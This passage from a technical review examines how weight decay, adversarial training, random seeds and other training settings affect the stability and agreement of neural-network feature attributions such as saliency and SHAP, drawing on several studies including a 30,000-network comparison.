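Shapley values have the same bound. For the bank's twenty inputs, the factor 2√d is about 8.9. This bound holds when the removed inputs are replaced by baseline values or by draws from their overall distribution. If the replacements depend on the remaining inputs, the bound has an extra term for how quickly that dependence changes. Weight decay doesn't affect this extra term.

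These bounds can be very loose. A layer that passes 100 values through unchanged has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 10, so three such layers give a bound of 1,000 when the true value is 1. The derivation shows that very small weights guarantee steady scores, but it would take an experiment to find out whether a modest amount of weight decay makes a noticeable difference.

Lin and colleagues trained fully connected networks to predict from 11 chemical measurements whether a white wine was rated above 6, and convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. They used weight decay values of 0, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01. They added random perturbations of four sizes to the test inputs and measured how much the attribution scores changed. Shapley values changed less as weight decay increased, on both datasets and at every perturbation size. Feature ablation and three other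 removal methods gave similar results. Test accuracy hardly changed with weight decay.

Lin and colleagues found similar trends when they compared the scores using correlations, which ignore the scores' overall size, so the improvement is more than a change of scale. Distance alone couldn't show this. If weight decay only halved the network's output, every score would halve and so would the distance between scores, but the ranking would be just as unstable. The perturbations were random, so the experiments don't show how stable the scores would be under perturbations deliberately chosen to change them.

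Larger networks also gave steadier scores with more weight decay. A ResNet-18 kept roughly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with weight decay from 0.0075 to 0.075, but high values reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes.

Saliency needs a different condition, because it is already a rate of change. What matters is how fast the gradient itself changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for a single unit, F(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth activation function. The gradient is H′(w·x)w, so

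‖∇F(x) − ∇F(x′)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x − x′‖

Halving the weights cuts this bound to a quarter. The bound doesn't cover ReLU networks, so their saliency can still jump even when the weights are small.

### Stable scores can be wrong

The five-position example shows that saliency can be stable without being correct. The standard network's saliency is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 for every input in the range where the formula holds, so it never identifies the position that carries the label. The adversarially trained network's saliency does identify it, but if the third input falls from 0.34 to 0.33, its saliency drops from 3 to 0.

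Weight decay does not discourage leakage in the standard network. A max-margin classifier separates the classes with the smallest possible weights, so penalising large weights favours the same solution. Consistent with this, the standard networks that Shah and colleagues tested on ordinary images had weight decay of 0.0005, and their saliency was often no better than random.

A correct attribution should also change when the model's behaviour changes. If a small perturbation changes the output a lot, an attribution that stays the same is probably missing something. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, criticise existing stability metrics for largely ignoring differences in the model's outputs. They argue that these metrics, which are meant to evaluate the attribution method, can instead reveal a weakness of the network.

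Weight decay may still affect which inputs a network uses. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) studied methods that train networks to ignore image regions that people have marked as irrelevant. On complex datasets, weight decay and the strength of the penalty on the marked regions were among the most critical settings for avoiding reliance on spurious features. In one case, though, weight decay made no difference. These networks also had human guidance, so the result doesn't show that weight decay alone would make a network use the right inputs.

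### Why robust networks have clearer gradients

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) give a geometric explanation in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. "Normal" here means perpendicular to a decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, and its gradient is always perpendicular to it. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and its boundary consists of many flat pieces. The gradient at an input depends only on the region that contains it. If the nearest piece of boundary is in a different region, the gradient may be far from perpendicular to that piece.

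If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance between an input x and the nearest boundary point x′, the gradients at the two points differ by at most λ‖x − x′‖. The gradient at x′ is perpendicular to the boundary. A smoother network has a smaller λ, so its saliency at x better indicates which inputs would change the decision.

The average distance between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the nearest decision boundary point found was 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 0.41 for an adversarially trained one. Part of this drop may reflect smaller gradients, because the distance isn't adjusted for their size. Saliency became more concentrated on the object, with the share of the scores inside its bounding box rising from 0.47 to 0.60. Another measure, based on the overlap between the box and the positively scored pixels, stayed at 0.33.

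This explanation covers a different problem from feature leakage. In the five-position example, both networks' gradients are perpendicular to the nearest boundary. The standard network leaks because its boundary is in the wrong place, so small changes at all five positions together can flip the label. Adversarial training moves that boundary and can also make gradients less erratic in networks where they vary a lot between regions.

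### The cost in accuracy

In ChaosMining, changes in training that improved predictions usually improved attributions too. Adversarial training is often an exception. Bhusal and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained convolutional networks on three datasets. Output-side instability measures how much saliency changes relative to the change in the network's outputs, and lower values are better.

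| Dataset | Accuracy, standard → adversarial | Concentration of saliency (Gini index) | Output-side instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 |
| Imagenette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 |

Adversarial training concentrated saliency on fewer pixels and made it more stable when the images contained random noise. It also made saliency less stable relative to changes in the network's output, which Bhusal and colleagues treat as a trade-off. Some of this increase in instability could arise because a robust network's outputs change less, so the same change in saliency is larger by comparison. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training reduced the instability on all three datasets and mostly preserved the concentration.

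Concentrated saliency wasn't consistently more faithful. In a test that removes the highest-scored pixels and measures the loss of accuracy, adversarial training raised saliency's score from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 0.13 on Imagenette and lowered it from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion MNIST. The Imagenette network barely became robust, with only 12.2% accuracy under attack, despite losing 25 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

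Developers who mainly want stable saliency may be able to avoid this drawback. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on Imagenette and searched for small perturbations that changed the direction of the gradient as much as possible. They measured sensitivity on a scale from 0, meaning no change in direction, to a maximum of about 2.

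| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity of saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

Stochastic gradient descent with a large learning rate tends to settle where the loss changes slowly as the weights change. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved, under several assumptions about training close to convergence, that the loss then also curves less as the inputs change. The large learning rate barely slowed training, while the gradient penalty made it about four times slower. Adversarial training didn't reduce accuracy here, perhaps because it added the error on attacked images to the ordinary error instead of replacing it. How much adversarial training reduces accuracy therefore depends on how the developer does it. ChaosMining also found that a higher learning rate helped, but with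 Adam, which this theory doesn't cover.

Clearer saliency maps can also make people trust a less accurate model more. Bhusal and colleagues showed saliency maps for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which network produced them. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 for the standard networks and 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones, which were about ten percentage points less accurate.

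## Networks that predict alike but give different attributions

Weight decay can make a network's attributions steadier when its input changes slightly, but a second network trained from a different seed may still give different attributions for the same input. Two networks' attributions can agree very little even when the networks are almost equally accurate.

### Telling networks apart by their attributions

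In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained several architectures repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, the order of the training examples or the dropout rate. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema (excess fluid). The digit models included an MLP with hidden layers of 412 and 512 units, several convolutional networks, ensembles of networks, and a support vector machine (SVM), which classifies an image by its similarity to selected training images. The researchers computed attributions with Integrated Gradients and with SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values.

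To measure consistency, they collected two networks' attributions for the same test images and trained a logistic regression to identify which network each attribution came from. If M is the accuracy of this regression, then

C = 1 − average of 2|M − 0.5| over all pairs of networks

Consistency is 1 when the regression is right half the time, as it would be by guessing, and 0 when it is always right. For two convolutional networks with different seeds, the regression was 97.3% accurate, so their consistency was 1 − 2 × (0.973 − 0.5), or about 0.05.

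| Model | Data | Accuracy | Consistency of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Digits | 98.1% | 0.07 |
| Network with two convolutional layers | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18 | Digits | 99.4% | 0.00 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99.1% | 0.22 |
| SVM | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | X-rays | 80.8% | 0.34 |

Integrated Gradients was no more consistent, with values of 0 for the two-layer convolutional network and 0.17 for DenseNet-121. Combining networks into an ensemble helped on the digits but barely on the X-rays.

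For the MLP, consistency was 0.066 when only the seed changed, 0.062 when only the order of the examples changed and 0.069 when only the dropout rate changed. Changing the dropout rate changed the attributions no more than changing the seed did. If a network trained with dropout and one trained without it give different attributions, the seed alone could be the reason. But all three values are so close to zero that the measure can't show which change matters most.

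A low value also doesn't mean that the networks rank different inputs first. If one network always gives a pixel at the edge a score of 0.001 and another always gives it 0.002, a regression can separate the networks perfectly from that pixel, even if all their other scores are identical. Networks can also disagree on every image and still have a consistency of 1. This happens if one network gives two inputs the scores (1, 0) on half the images and (0, 1) on the rest, while the other network does the reverse. The regression gets the same mixture of scores from both, so it can't tell the networks apart better than chance.

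The SVM's consistency is high mostly because its training problem has a single best solution, so the seed and the order of the examples hardly affect the result. The SVM is still a useful control, because random sampling within SHAP should have lowered its consistency as well. High consistency doesn't show that the SVM's attributions are more correct, since a method that gave every input the same score would have a consistency of 1.

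### Whether the network or the attribution method is responsible

Watson and colleagues also calculated two standard quality scores. Infidelity multiplies each attribution by a change in the corresponding input, adds the products, and compares the sum with the resulting change in the network's output. Sensitivity measures how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. Across the models, consistency correlated at 0.4 with infidelity and −0.3 with sensitivity. The paper reports SHAP consistency for only nine models, and with nine points a correlation would need to be about 0.67 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

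There is little reason to expect a strong correlation, because infidelity measures an attribution only against its own network. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, and one network outputs x₁ while the other outputs x₂. Their predictions are identical, and their attributions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each have an infidelity of zero, yet the attributions disagree completely. Attributions can therefore have good quality scores at any level of consistency between networks.

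To find where the networks differed, Watson and colleagues compared the hidden layers of convolutional networks trained with different seeds. They used SVCCA, which records each layer's activations on the same images, keeps the main directions of variation, and finds the combinations of units in the two networks that correlate most strongly, so it can match layers that hold the same information in different units. The final layers were similar, but the earlier layers were not, especially the convolutional ones.

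The similar final layers are unsurprising, because both networks give nearly the same outputs. Watson and colleagues argue that attributions differ because they depend on the whole network, including the dissimilar layers. That doesn't follow for SHAP or Integrated Gradients, which depend only on the network's outputs. Hidden layers can change without changing any output, as in the earlier example with two rescaled units.

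A more likely reason is that both methods evaluate the networks on images unlike the training data. SHAP replaces some pixels, and Integrated Gradients fades the image in from a baseline. Two networks can agree on complete digits but disagree on these altered ones. The differences between their early layers make this plausible, and comparing their outputs on the altered images would test it directly.

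Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, compared the randomness of training with the randomness of the explanation method. For each of four online courses, Swamy's team trained five networks with different seeds to predict from students' clicks whether they would pass. The team explained the networks' predictions for 100 students using a counterfactual method, which scores features by the changes that would alter the prediction. They then reran the method five times on the most accurate network.

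The scores varied far more between networks than between reruns. On two of the courses, they hardly varied between reruns. On another, the time a student spent watching videos in week 10 scored 0 for one network and 0.34 for another, although all the networks were about 98% accurate. With SHAP and LIME, however, the scores also varied a lot between reruns, so a difference between two networks' attributions may partly be sampling noise.

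Adversarial training, which can make saliency more selective, also helped here with the counterfactual method. On one course it reduced the share of features counted as important from 18% to 5%, and on some courses it made the scores vary less between seeds. These improvements didn't reliably extend to SHAP or LIME.

A seed controls a network's starting weights, the order of the training examples and which units dropout switches off. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks that differed in only one of these factors. The networks were MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, trained on three tabular datasets. For pairs of networks with similar accuracy that predicted the same class, they measured how much the highest-scored inputs overlapped.

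The overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights differed, and varying all three sources together gave much the same result as varying the starting weights alone. Four attribution methods showed the same pattern. However, all the networks in the other two groups shared a single set of starting weights, so a different set might have given a smaller or larger contrast. The importance of starting weights may help explain why the DenseNets in the X-ray experiment, which all started from a pretrained network, were more consistent than the digit networks.

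### Identical predictions, different rankings

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested how often models that make the same prediction give different attributions for it. The main experiment used four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets from fields including medicine, finance and criminal justice. It kept only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, on average 68.3% of them. For each case and each pair of models, Thackshanaramana calculated the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP scores, making 93,510 comparisons in total.

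The rank correlation was below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of the comparisons. With five inputs, the correlation is exactly 0.5 if the two models' rankings are the same except that the first and third inputs are swapped, and so are the fourth and fifth.

That figure includes no neural networks. A separate comparison added MLPs:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
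|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree-based and tree-based | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| MLP and MLP | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| MLP and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| MLP and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Substantial disagreement was more than three times as common between two MLPs as between two tree-based models. This complicates the paper's main claim, that the type of model drives the disagreement. Thackshanaramana suggests that the MLPs differ because training ends at different solutions, and calls the result a limitation of the paper's account.

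We can also learn little about networks from the strongest evidence for the main claim. Attributions from two XGBoost tree ensembles trained on identical data with different seeds had a rank correlation of 1.000, while those from XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. But by default, XGBoost uses every row and column to build every tree, so changing the seed changes almost nothing. An MLP's seed determines its starting weights, so the same experiment with MLPs would not give a correlation of 1.

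"Identical predictions" here means the same predicted class. One model might score an applicant's risk of default at 51% and another at 99%, and both would predict default. SHAP explains these scores, not the classes, so some of the disagreement in attributions arises because the models' scores differ.

Rank correlation also gives weight to the order of inputs that hardly matter. Suppose two networks with 105 inputs rank the five predictive ones first, in the same order, and the other 100 at random. Their expected rank correlation is only about 0.14, although both have a perfect FPrec. This may partly explain why disagreement was more common on datasets with more features. It can't explain all the disagreement, because 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features and 8.0% had none in common.

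### Whether more data would remove the disagreement

The paper includes a theorem on why a tree-based model and a linear model can keep disagreeing no matter how much data they are trained on. It applies when the target contains an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another.

For example, suppose the target is x₁x₂ and the inputs are independent, each with a mean of 1. A flexible model can learn the product, while the best linear model is x₁ + x₂ − 1. Take a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.2, and suppose that an output above 0.3 counts as a prediction of default.

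| Model | Output | Shapley values of x₁, x₂ | Largest in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6, −1.2 | x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1.2 | 1.0, −0.8 | x₁ |

Both models predict default, but their attributions differ on which input mattered more. More data would not remove this difference, because the linear model is already the best linear fit.

The theorem compares the average agreement between two tree-based models with that between a tree-based model and a linear model. According to Thackshanaramana, the difference disappears only if the target has no interactions or both classes of model can approximate the same functions. The paper extends this result to any two classes of model, including neural networks.

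This condition should depend on whether both model classes can represent the target, whatever other functions they can represent. Quadratic and cubic formulas are different classes, but both can learn x₁x₂ exactly, so with enough data their attributions would agree. The target a² + b has no interactions, but a linear model can't represent a². If a is distributed symmetrically around zero, the linear model gives a no weight, while a tree-based model gives it credit.

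The distinction matters for MLPs that differ only in width or depth. With enough units, a ReLU network with one or more hidden layers can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, so depth creates no permanent gap if the width is unlimited. At a fixed depth, a network of width 200 can represent everything that one of width 100 can, because it can set the extra units' outgoing weights to zero, but the reverse isn't true. The theorem, read literally, would allow a permanent gap between them, but under the corrected condition a gap remains only if 100 units are too few for the target.

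A network with 100 units has more than enough to represent a formula such as sin(a), so if two such networks give different attributions, the difference must come mostly from limited data and from training. This is consistent with the explanations of ChaosMining's width effect, such as memorising noise, which all concern what the network learned from 8,000 examples.

More data would not remove every difference that comes from training, though, because dropout and weight decay change what training minimises. In the earlier linear example, dropout gave some weight to postcode even when there was enough data for ordinary regression to give it none. Attributions from networks trained with and without dropout could therefore disagree however much data is used.

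The data can also fit more than one function. The theorem's proof assumes that models which converge to the same predictions also converge to the same SHAP scores. That assumption fails in the example where two inputs are always equal, if SHAP replaces one input without the other. The network that outputs x₁ and the network that outputs x₂ agree on all real cases but respond differently to the altered ones.

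In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) used five datasets to test how sample size affects agreement between models' SHAP scores. They compared the scores of several well-performing models with the average of those models' scores at the largest sample size. On three datasets, the scores moved closer to this average as the training set grew, with correlations between sample size and agreement of 0.77 to 0.88. On a fourth, the models agreed even with little data, and on the fifth, none of them learned the task well. Below 128 examples, the scores varied a lot. The study included no neural networks, so it doesn't show how quickly MLPs' scores would converge.

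A direct test would be to train MLPs of two widths on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 generated examples, with several seeds each. If, as the training set grows, attributions from networks of different widths become as similar as those from networks that differ only in their seed, width itself has no lasting effect on the attributions.

### Whether disagreement is an error

The main objection to treating disagreement as a fault is that the two networks may use different features. If they do, a method that gives both the same scores is wrong about at least one. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes this point about retrained models, whose attributions may differ because the models behave differently rather than because the explanation method is noisy.

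In feature ablation with a fixed baseline, two networks can get different scores only if they give different outputs for the original input or for the input with one feature replaced by its baseline value. Any difference in scores therefore reflects a real difference between the networks, even if it appears only on inputs that never occur in practice.

Swamy makes a similar comparison with teachers: two teachers can judge the same student differently without either being wrong. In interviews reported in the thesis, education researchers saw pairs of teaching assistants or models give conflicting reasons about a student. The researchers trusted the models less as the disagreement grew, but their trust in the assistants didn't fall, even though the assistants and models gave the same reasons.

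The objection succeeds if the goal is fidelity to a particular network. An applicant rejected by a bank's network wants to know what that network responded to, regardless of what another network would have used. The low consistency that Watson and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that SHAP or Integrated Gradients misdescribed any network, and the researchers themselves place the problem in the networks and how we train them.

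Thackshanaramana disputes the related view that different models capture complementary aspects of the data, arguing that this would not concentrate disagreement in particular cases. When average agreement among four models on a case was high, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was low. But complementary models could also disagree mainly in particular cases, because two models can behave alike for most applicants and differ only for, say, those with high incomes and high debts. The result helps predict where models will disagree, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

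People often read attributions as facts about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the attributions as evidence about the data, such as which product features customers prefer. If one network predicting loan default ranks income first and an equally accurate one ranks debt first, each attribution can be faithful to its own network, but at most one can be right about which feature matters most for default.

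The size of the disagreement even limits how good feature recovery can be. Suppose a task has k predictive features, and two networks' top-k lists share a fraction s of their entries. Each predictive feature that appears on both lists must be one of the sk shared entries, and there are only k predictive features in total. The two lists together therefore contain at most k + sk correct entries, so

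average FPrec ≤ (1 + s)/2

If the bank's two networks share only two of their top five inputs, s is 0.4 and their average FPrec is at most 0.7. To calculate this limit, the bank needs to know how many inputs are predictive, but not which ones.

Agreement between networks doesn't guarantee that their attributions are correct. Two networks can share all five of their top inputs and have an FPrec of zero. For example, networks trained with the same dropout rate might all wrongly give some credit to postcode. Retraining with new seeds can't reveal an error that the training recipe produces every time.

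Agreement between models' attributions still seems to be informative. Wang and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true relationships, and found that attributions matched the truth better when equally accurate models agreed on them, especially on the relative importance of features. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. High accuracy was necessary for good attributions but didn't guarantee them, and correlation between features was the main property of the data that made attributions worse.

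Disagreement can also matter to someone who cares only about fidelity, if the network changes. Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that debt was the main reason, and the applicant spends a year paying it off. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its network with a new seed, and the new network relies mainly on income. Both explanations are correct about their networks, but raising their income would now help the applicant more than paying off the debt did.

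## Thirty thousand image classifiers trained with random settings

A new seed can change a network's attributions even when every setting stays the same, so we can learn little about a setting's effect by comparing two networks. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) used about 30,000 networks for each of four image datasets. They measured how much the settings changed the networks' predictions and attributions, and asked whether the two changes were correlated.

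### The collection

The networks come from *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020), a study of whether a network's accuracy can be predicted from its weights alone. They all have the same small architecture, with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each. Each filter responds to a pattern wherever it occurs in the image. The network averages the response of each filter in the last convolutional layer over the whole image and passes the 16 averages to a final layer with one output per class. Each network has 4,970 weights and constants in total.

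The datasets are MNIST, Fashion MNIST and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. For every network, Unterthiner and colleagues drew each setting independently at random:

| Setting | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD, Adam or RMSProp |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| Weight decay | 0.00000001 to 0.01 |
| Dropout rate | 0 to 0.7 |
| Variance of the starting weights | 0.001 to 0.5 |
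| Type of starting weights | Five standard schemes |
| Activation function | ReLU or tanh |
| Share of the training data used | 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% |

Each network trained for 86 epochs, whether or not it had converged by then. Numerical failures removed only 19 of the 120,000 networks.

Many of the rest learned little. On the three datasets with balanced classes, the most common accuracy was about 10%, which is chance. The best network reached 56% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on the house numbers. Unterthiner and colleagues saw no overfitting, even in networks trained on a tenth of the data, probably because the architecture is small. In ChaosMining, by contrast, most of the results looked like effects of overfitting. If dropout or weight decay changes attributions in these classifiers, it probably does so in some way other than by reducing overfitting.

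### What random assignment adds

About 10,000 networks per dataset used Adam and about 10,000 used SGD. The optimiser was assigned at random, so the two groups have nearly the same mix of learning rates, dropout rates and starting weights. A systematic difference between them is therefore an effect of the optimiser. Networks from a public repository wouldn't support this conclusion, because developers who choose Adam may also tend to choose lower learning rates.

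Random assignment gives an estimate of dropout's average effect over the other settings, whereas a one-at-a-time sweep estimates its effect only when the others are at their defaults. Every network also helps to estimate the effect of every setting. There are enough networks to study combinations of settings, since the optimisers, activation functions, types of starting weights and amounts of data combine in 120 ways, with about 250 networks per dataset for each.

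An average can still hide an interaction between settings. If dropout raised a score by 0.1 under Adam and lowered it by 0.1 under SGD, its average effect over the two optimisers would be zero.

Combinations of settings seem to matter, at least for accuracy. The best predictor, which used all the settings, explained 92–94% of the variation in accuracy between networks. The learning rate alone explained less than 4%, and Unterthiner and colleagues report that the other settings did similarly badly on their own. A simpler predictor, which adds up a contribution from each setting and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, explained 61–69%. The gap between the two predictors reflects both interactions between settings and settings that lower accuracy at both ends of their range.

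The effects also depend on the ranges from which the settings were drawn. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with SGD did significantly worse than those trained with Adam or RMSProp, but the learning rates for all three optimisers came from the same range, which may not have suited SGD.

### Putting two effects on one scale

For a given image, the optimiser's treatment effect on the prediction is the difference between the predictions of networks trained with Adam and those of networks trained with SGD. Its treatment effect on the attribution is the corresponding difference in attribution scores. The two effects are hard to compare because a prediction consists of ten class scores, while an attribution for a greyscale CIFAR-10 image consists of 1,024 pixel scores in different units.

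Karimi and colleagues made the two comparable with kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two outcomes are. A common one is the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2s²)

It equals 1 for identical outcomes and approaches 0 for very different ones. The width s determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. If a and a′ stand for outcomes from the Adam networks, and b and b′ for outcomes from the SGD networks, the effect of the optimiser can be written as

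effect² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

This is zero if the two groups produce the same outcomes equally often, and large if networks with the same optimiser resemble each other much more than they resemble networks with the other optimiser.

With a single network in each group, the formula reduces to effect² = 2 − 2k(a, b). Suppose we look at the predicted probability of one class and at the scores of two pixels:

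| Outcome | Adam | SGD | Distance | Width s | k(a, b) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Attribution | (5, 1) | (2, 5) | 5 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

The attributions are further apart in raw numbers, but the optimiser had a larger effect on the prediction after allowing for how much each outcome usually varies. This comparison depends on the widths; with a width of 5 for the attributions, both effects would be 0.89. The main results therefore concern the correlation between the two effects, which is a safer comparison than which effect is larger.

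### Shuffling the predictions

A setting can change an attribution by changing the prediction being explained, or it can do so while the prediction stays the same. Karimi and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by shuffling the predictions so that they no longer matched the attributions. Any influence of the setting on the attributions that remains after the shuffling can't have come through the original predictions.

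The separation is imperfect. The network's weights and the image determine both the prediction and the attribution, so the prediction isn't really a step on the way to the attribution. Saliency, for example, uses the prediction only to choose which class's output to differentiate, and computes the gradient from the weights. Shuffling can remove the influence of that choice, but it can't produce a network with the same weights and different predictions.

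Influence that bypasses the prediction isn't necessarily a fault either, because two networks can make the same prediction using different features.

### Results by accuracy

Karimi and colleagues compared four attribution methods: saliency, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map by combining the filter responses in the last convolutional layer, weighted by how strongly each filter affects the class's output. The researchers grouped the networks by accuracy and examined how the two effects were related in each group.

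For saliency and Integrated Gradients, the correlation between a setting's effect on the prediction and its effect on the attribution was stronger in more accurate networks. The correlation peaked at around 0.5, according to the caption of one plot, which means that a straight-line relationship with one effect accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

Their main conclusion, however, is that the relationship was far from that of an ideal explanation, and that the shortfall was larger in better networks, the ones people are likely to deploy.

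The correlation can rise while the shortfall grows if the ideal correlation rises faster with accuracy. This would be impossible if the ideal were fixed at 1. Suppose an ideal explanation would have a correlation of 0.3 in weak networks and 0.8 in accurate ones, while saliency goes from 0.2 to 0.5. The shortfall then grows from 0.1 to 0.3. A rising ideal makes sense here because there is very little for an explanation to track in a network that gives nearly every image the same label.

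Another caption describes a drop in the top 1% of networks, which is compatible with the rise if the correlation rises over most of the range and falls at the very end. Unless the ideal falls too, the drop also widens the shortfall, so it fits the main conclusion.

I would not, however, read much into the last group alone.

The top 1% contains only about 300 networks per dataset, or 100 per optimiser if the optimisers are equally represented. Chance differences between groups this small can look like real effects. If the average similarity between two networks' outcomes is 0.5, the formula above gives an effect of about 0.1 for two groups of 100 networks even when the setting does nothing, compared with about 0.01 for two groups of 10,000.

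A ceiling on accuracy could also produce the drop. Two digit classifiers that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of the images, so a setting can change their predictions only slightly, while their attributions can still vary. When one of the two effects varies so little, the correlation tends to fall. The best CIFAR-10 networks are far from that ceiling, so a drop on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 would support this explanation.

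### Why accuracy groups weaken the causal claim

Sorting the networks by accuracy undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because accuracy depends on the settings. Suppose 30,000 networks were split equally among the four combinations of Adam or SGD and low or high dropout, and only those with SGD and high dropout failed to learn. The accurate SGD networks would then all have low dropout, while half of the accurate Adam networks would have high dropout, so a comparison of the two optimisers would also reflect the difference in dropout.

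| Networks that learned | Low dropout | High dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| SGD | 7,500 | 0 |

Among the networks that learned, half of those trained with Adam have high dropout, but none of those trained with SGD do. If high dropout changes attributions and the optimiser doesn't, the two optimisers will still appear to differ. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* acknowledges the problem in an appendix. It is likely to matter on CIFAR-10, where SGD did so much worse that the top groups must contain relatively few SGD-trained networks.

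Accuracy also wasn't assigned at random, so accurate networks differ from inaccurate ones in their learning rates, dropout rates and amounts of data, any of which could be responsible for the larger shortfall. The effects estimated over the whole collection don't have this problem, but they average over thousands of networks that nobody would use.

### What the effects leave out

All the networks had the same architecture, so the results don't show how width or depth affects attributions. Unterthiner and colleagues trained a further 10,000 MLPs on each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, randomising the same settings as well as the width, which was 8, 16, 32 or 64 units per layer. Applying the same analysis to these networks, about 2,500 per width on each dataset, would show how much width changes attributions on average.

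Karimi and colleagues also set negative attribution scores to zero, which can hide a connection between prediction and attribution. Suppose the Integrated Gradients scores of two regions of an image are 3 and −2 in one network, and 3 and −4 in another. The totals are 1 and −1, so by completeness the networks' outputs differ if their baseline outputs are equal. With the negative scores set to zero, both networks have scores of 3 and 0, so their attributions look the same. This step may account for some of the measured shortfall, and repeating the analysis with signed scores would show how much.

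The most important limit is that nobody knows which pixels should get high scores in these images, so the study measures how attributions depend on settings, not whether they are correct. An attribution that gave every pixel the predicted probability as its score would follow the prediction perfectly but would be useless for finding out which pixels mattered. A close relationship with the prediction therefore doesn't guarantee fidelity or feature recovery, and a loose one doesn't show that a method has failed.

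### Later work

The collection has one seed per combination of settings, so it can't show how much two networks with identical settings would differ. Unterthiner and colleagues avoided repeated seeds to keep near-duplicates out of their test data. In another collection they examined, the gap between training and test accuracy varied about a hundred times less between seeds than between networks in general.

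Attributions are less stable than that. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, observed that the gradients of image classifiers vary considerably with the random starting weights. Some attribution methods were noisier than others, but all the methods they tested, including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, could produce qualitatively different attributions. When a setting's effect is averaged over thousands of networks, random seeds add noise, especially in small groups, but don't bias the average.

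*Hyper-Representations* (2024) describes collections of networks that could separate the effect of the settings from that of the random seed. One collection trains networks with ten random seeds at every point in a grid of settings, and others use fixed seeds. The differences among the ten networks at one grid point come from the seed, so one can check whether networks at different points differ by more than that.

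*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats the attributions from all acceptable settings as a population. It examines whether that population contains one explanation or several, and whether any single model's attributions match the average. If half the networks give two inputs the scores (1, 0) and the other half give them (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which matches none of the networks. A treatment effect can also be an average over groups of networks that respond to a setting in quite different ways.

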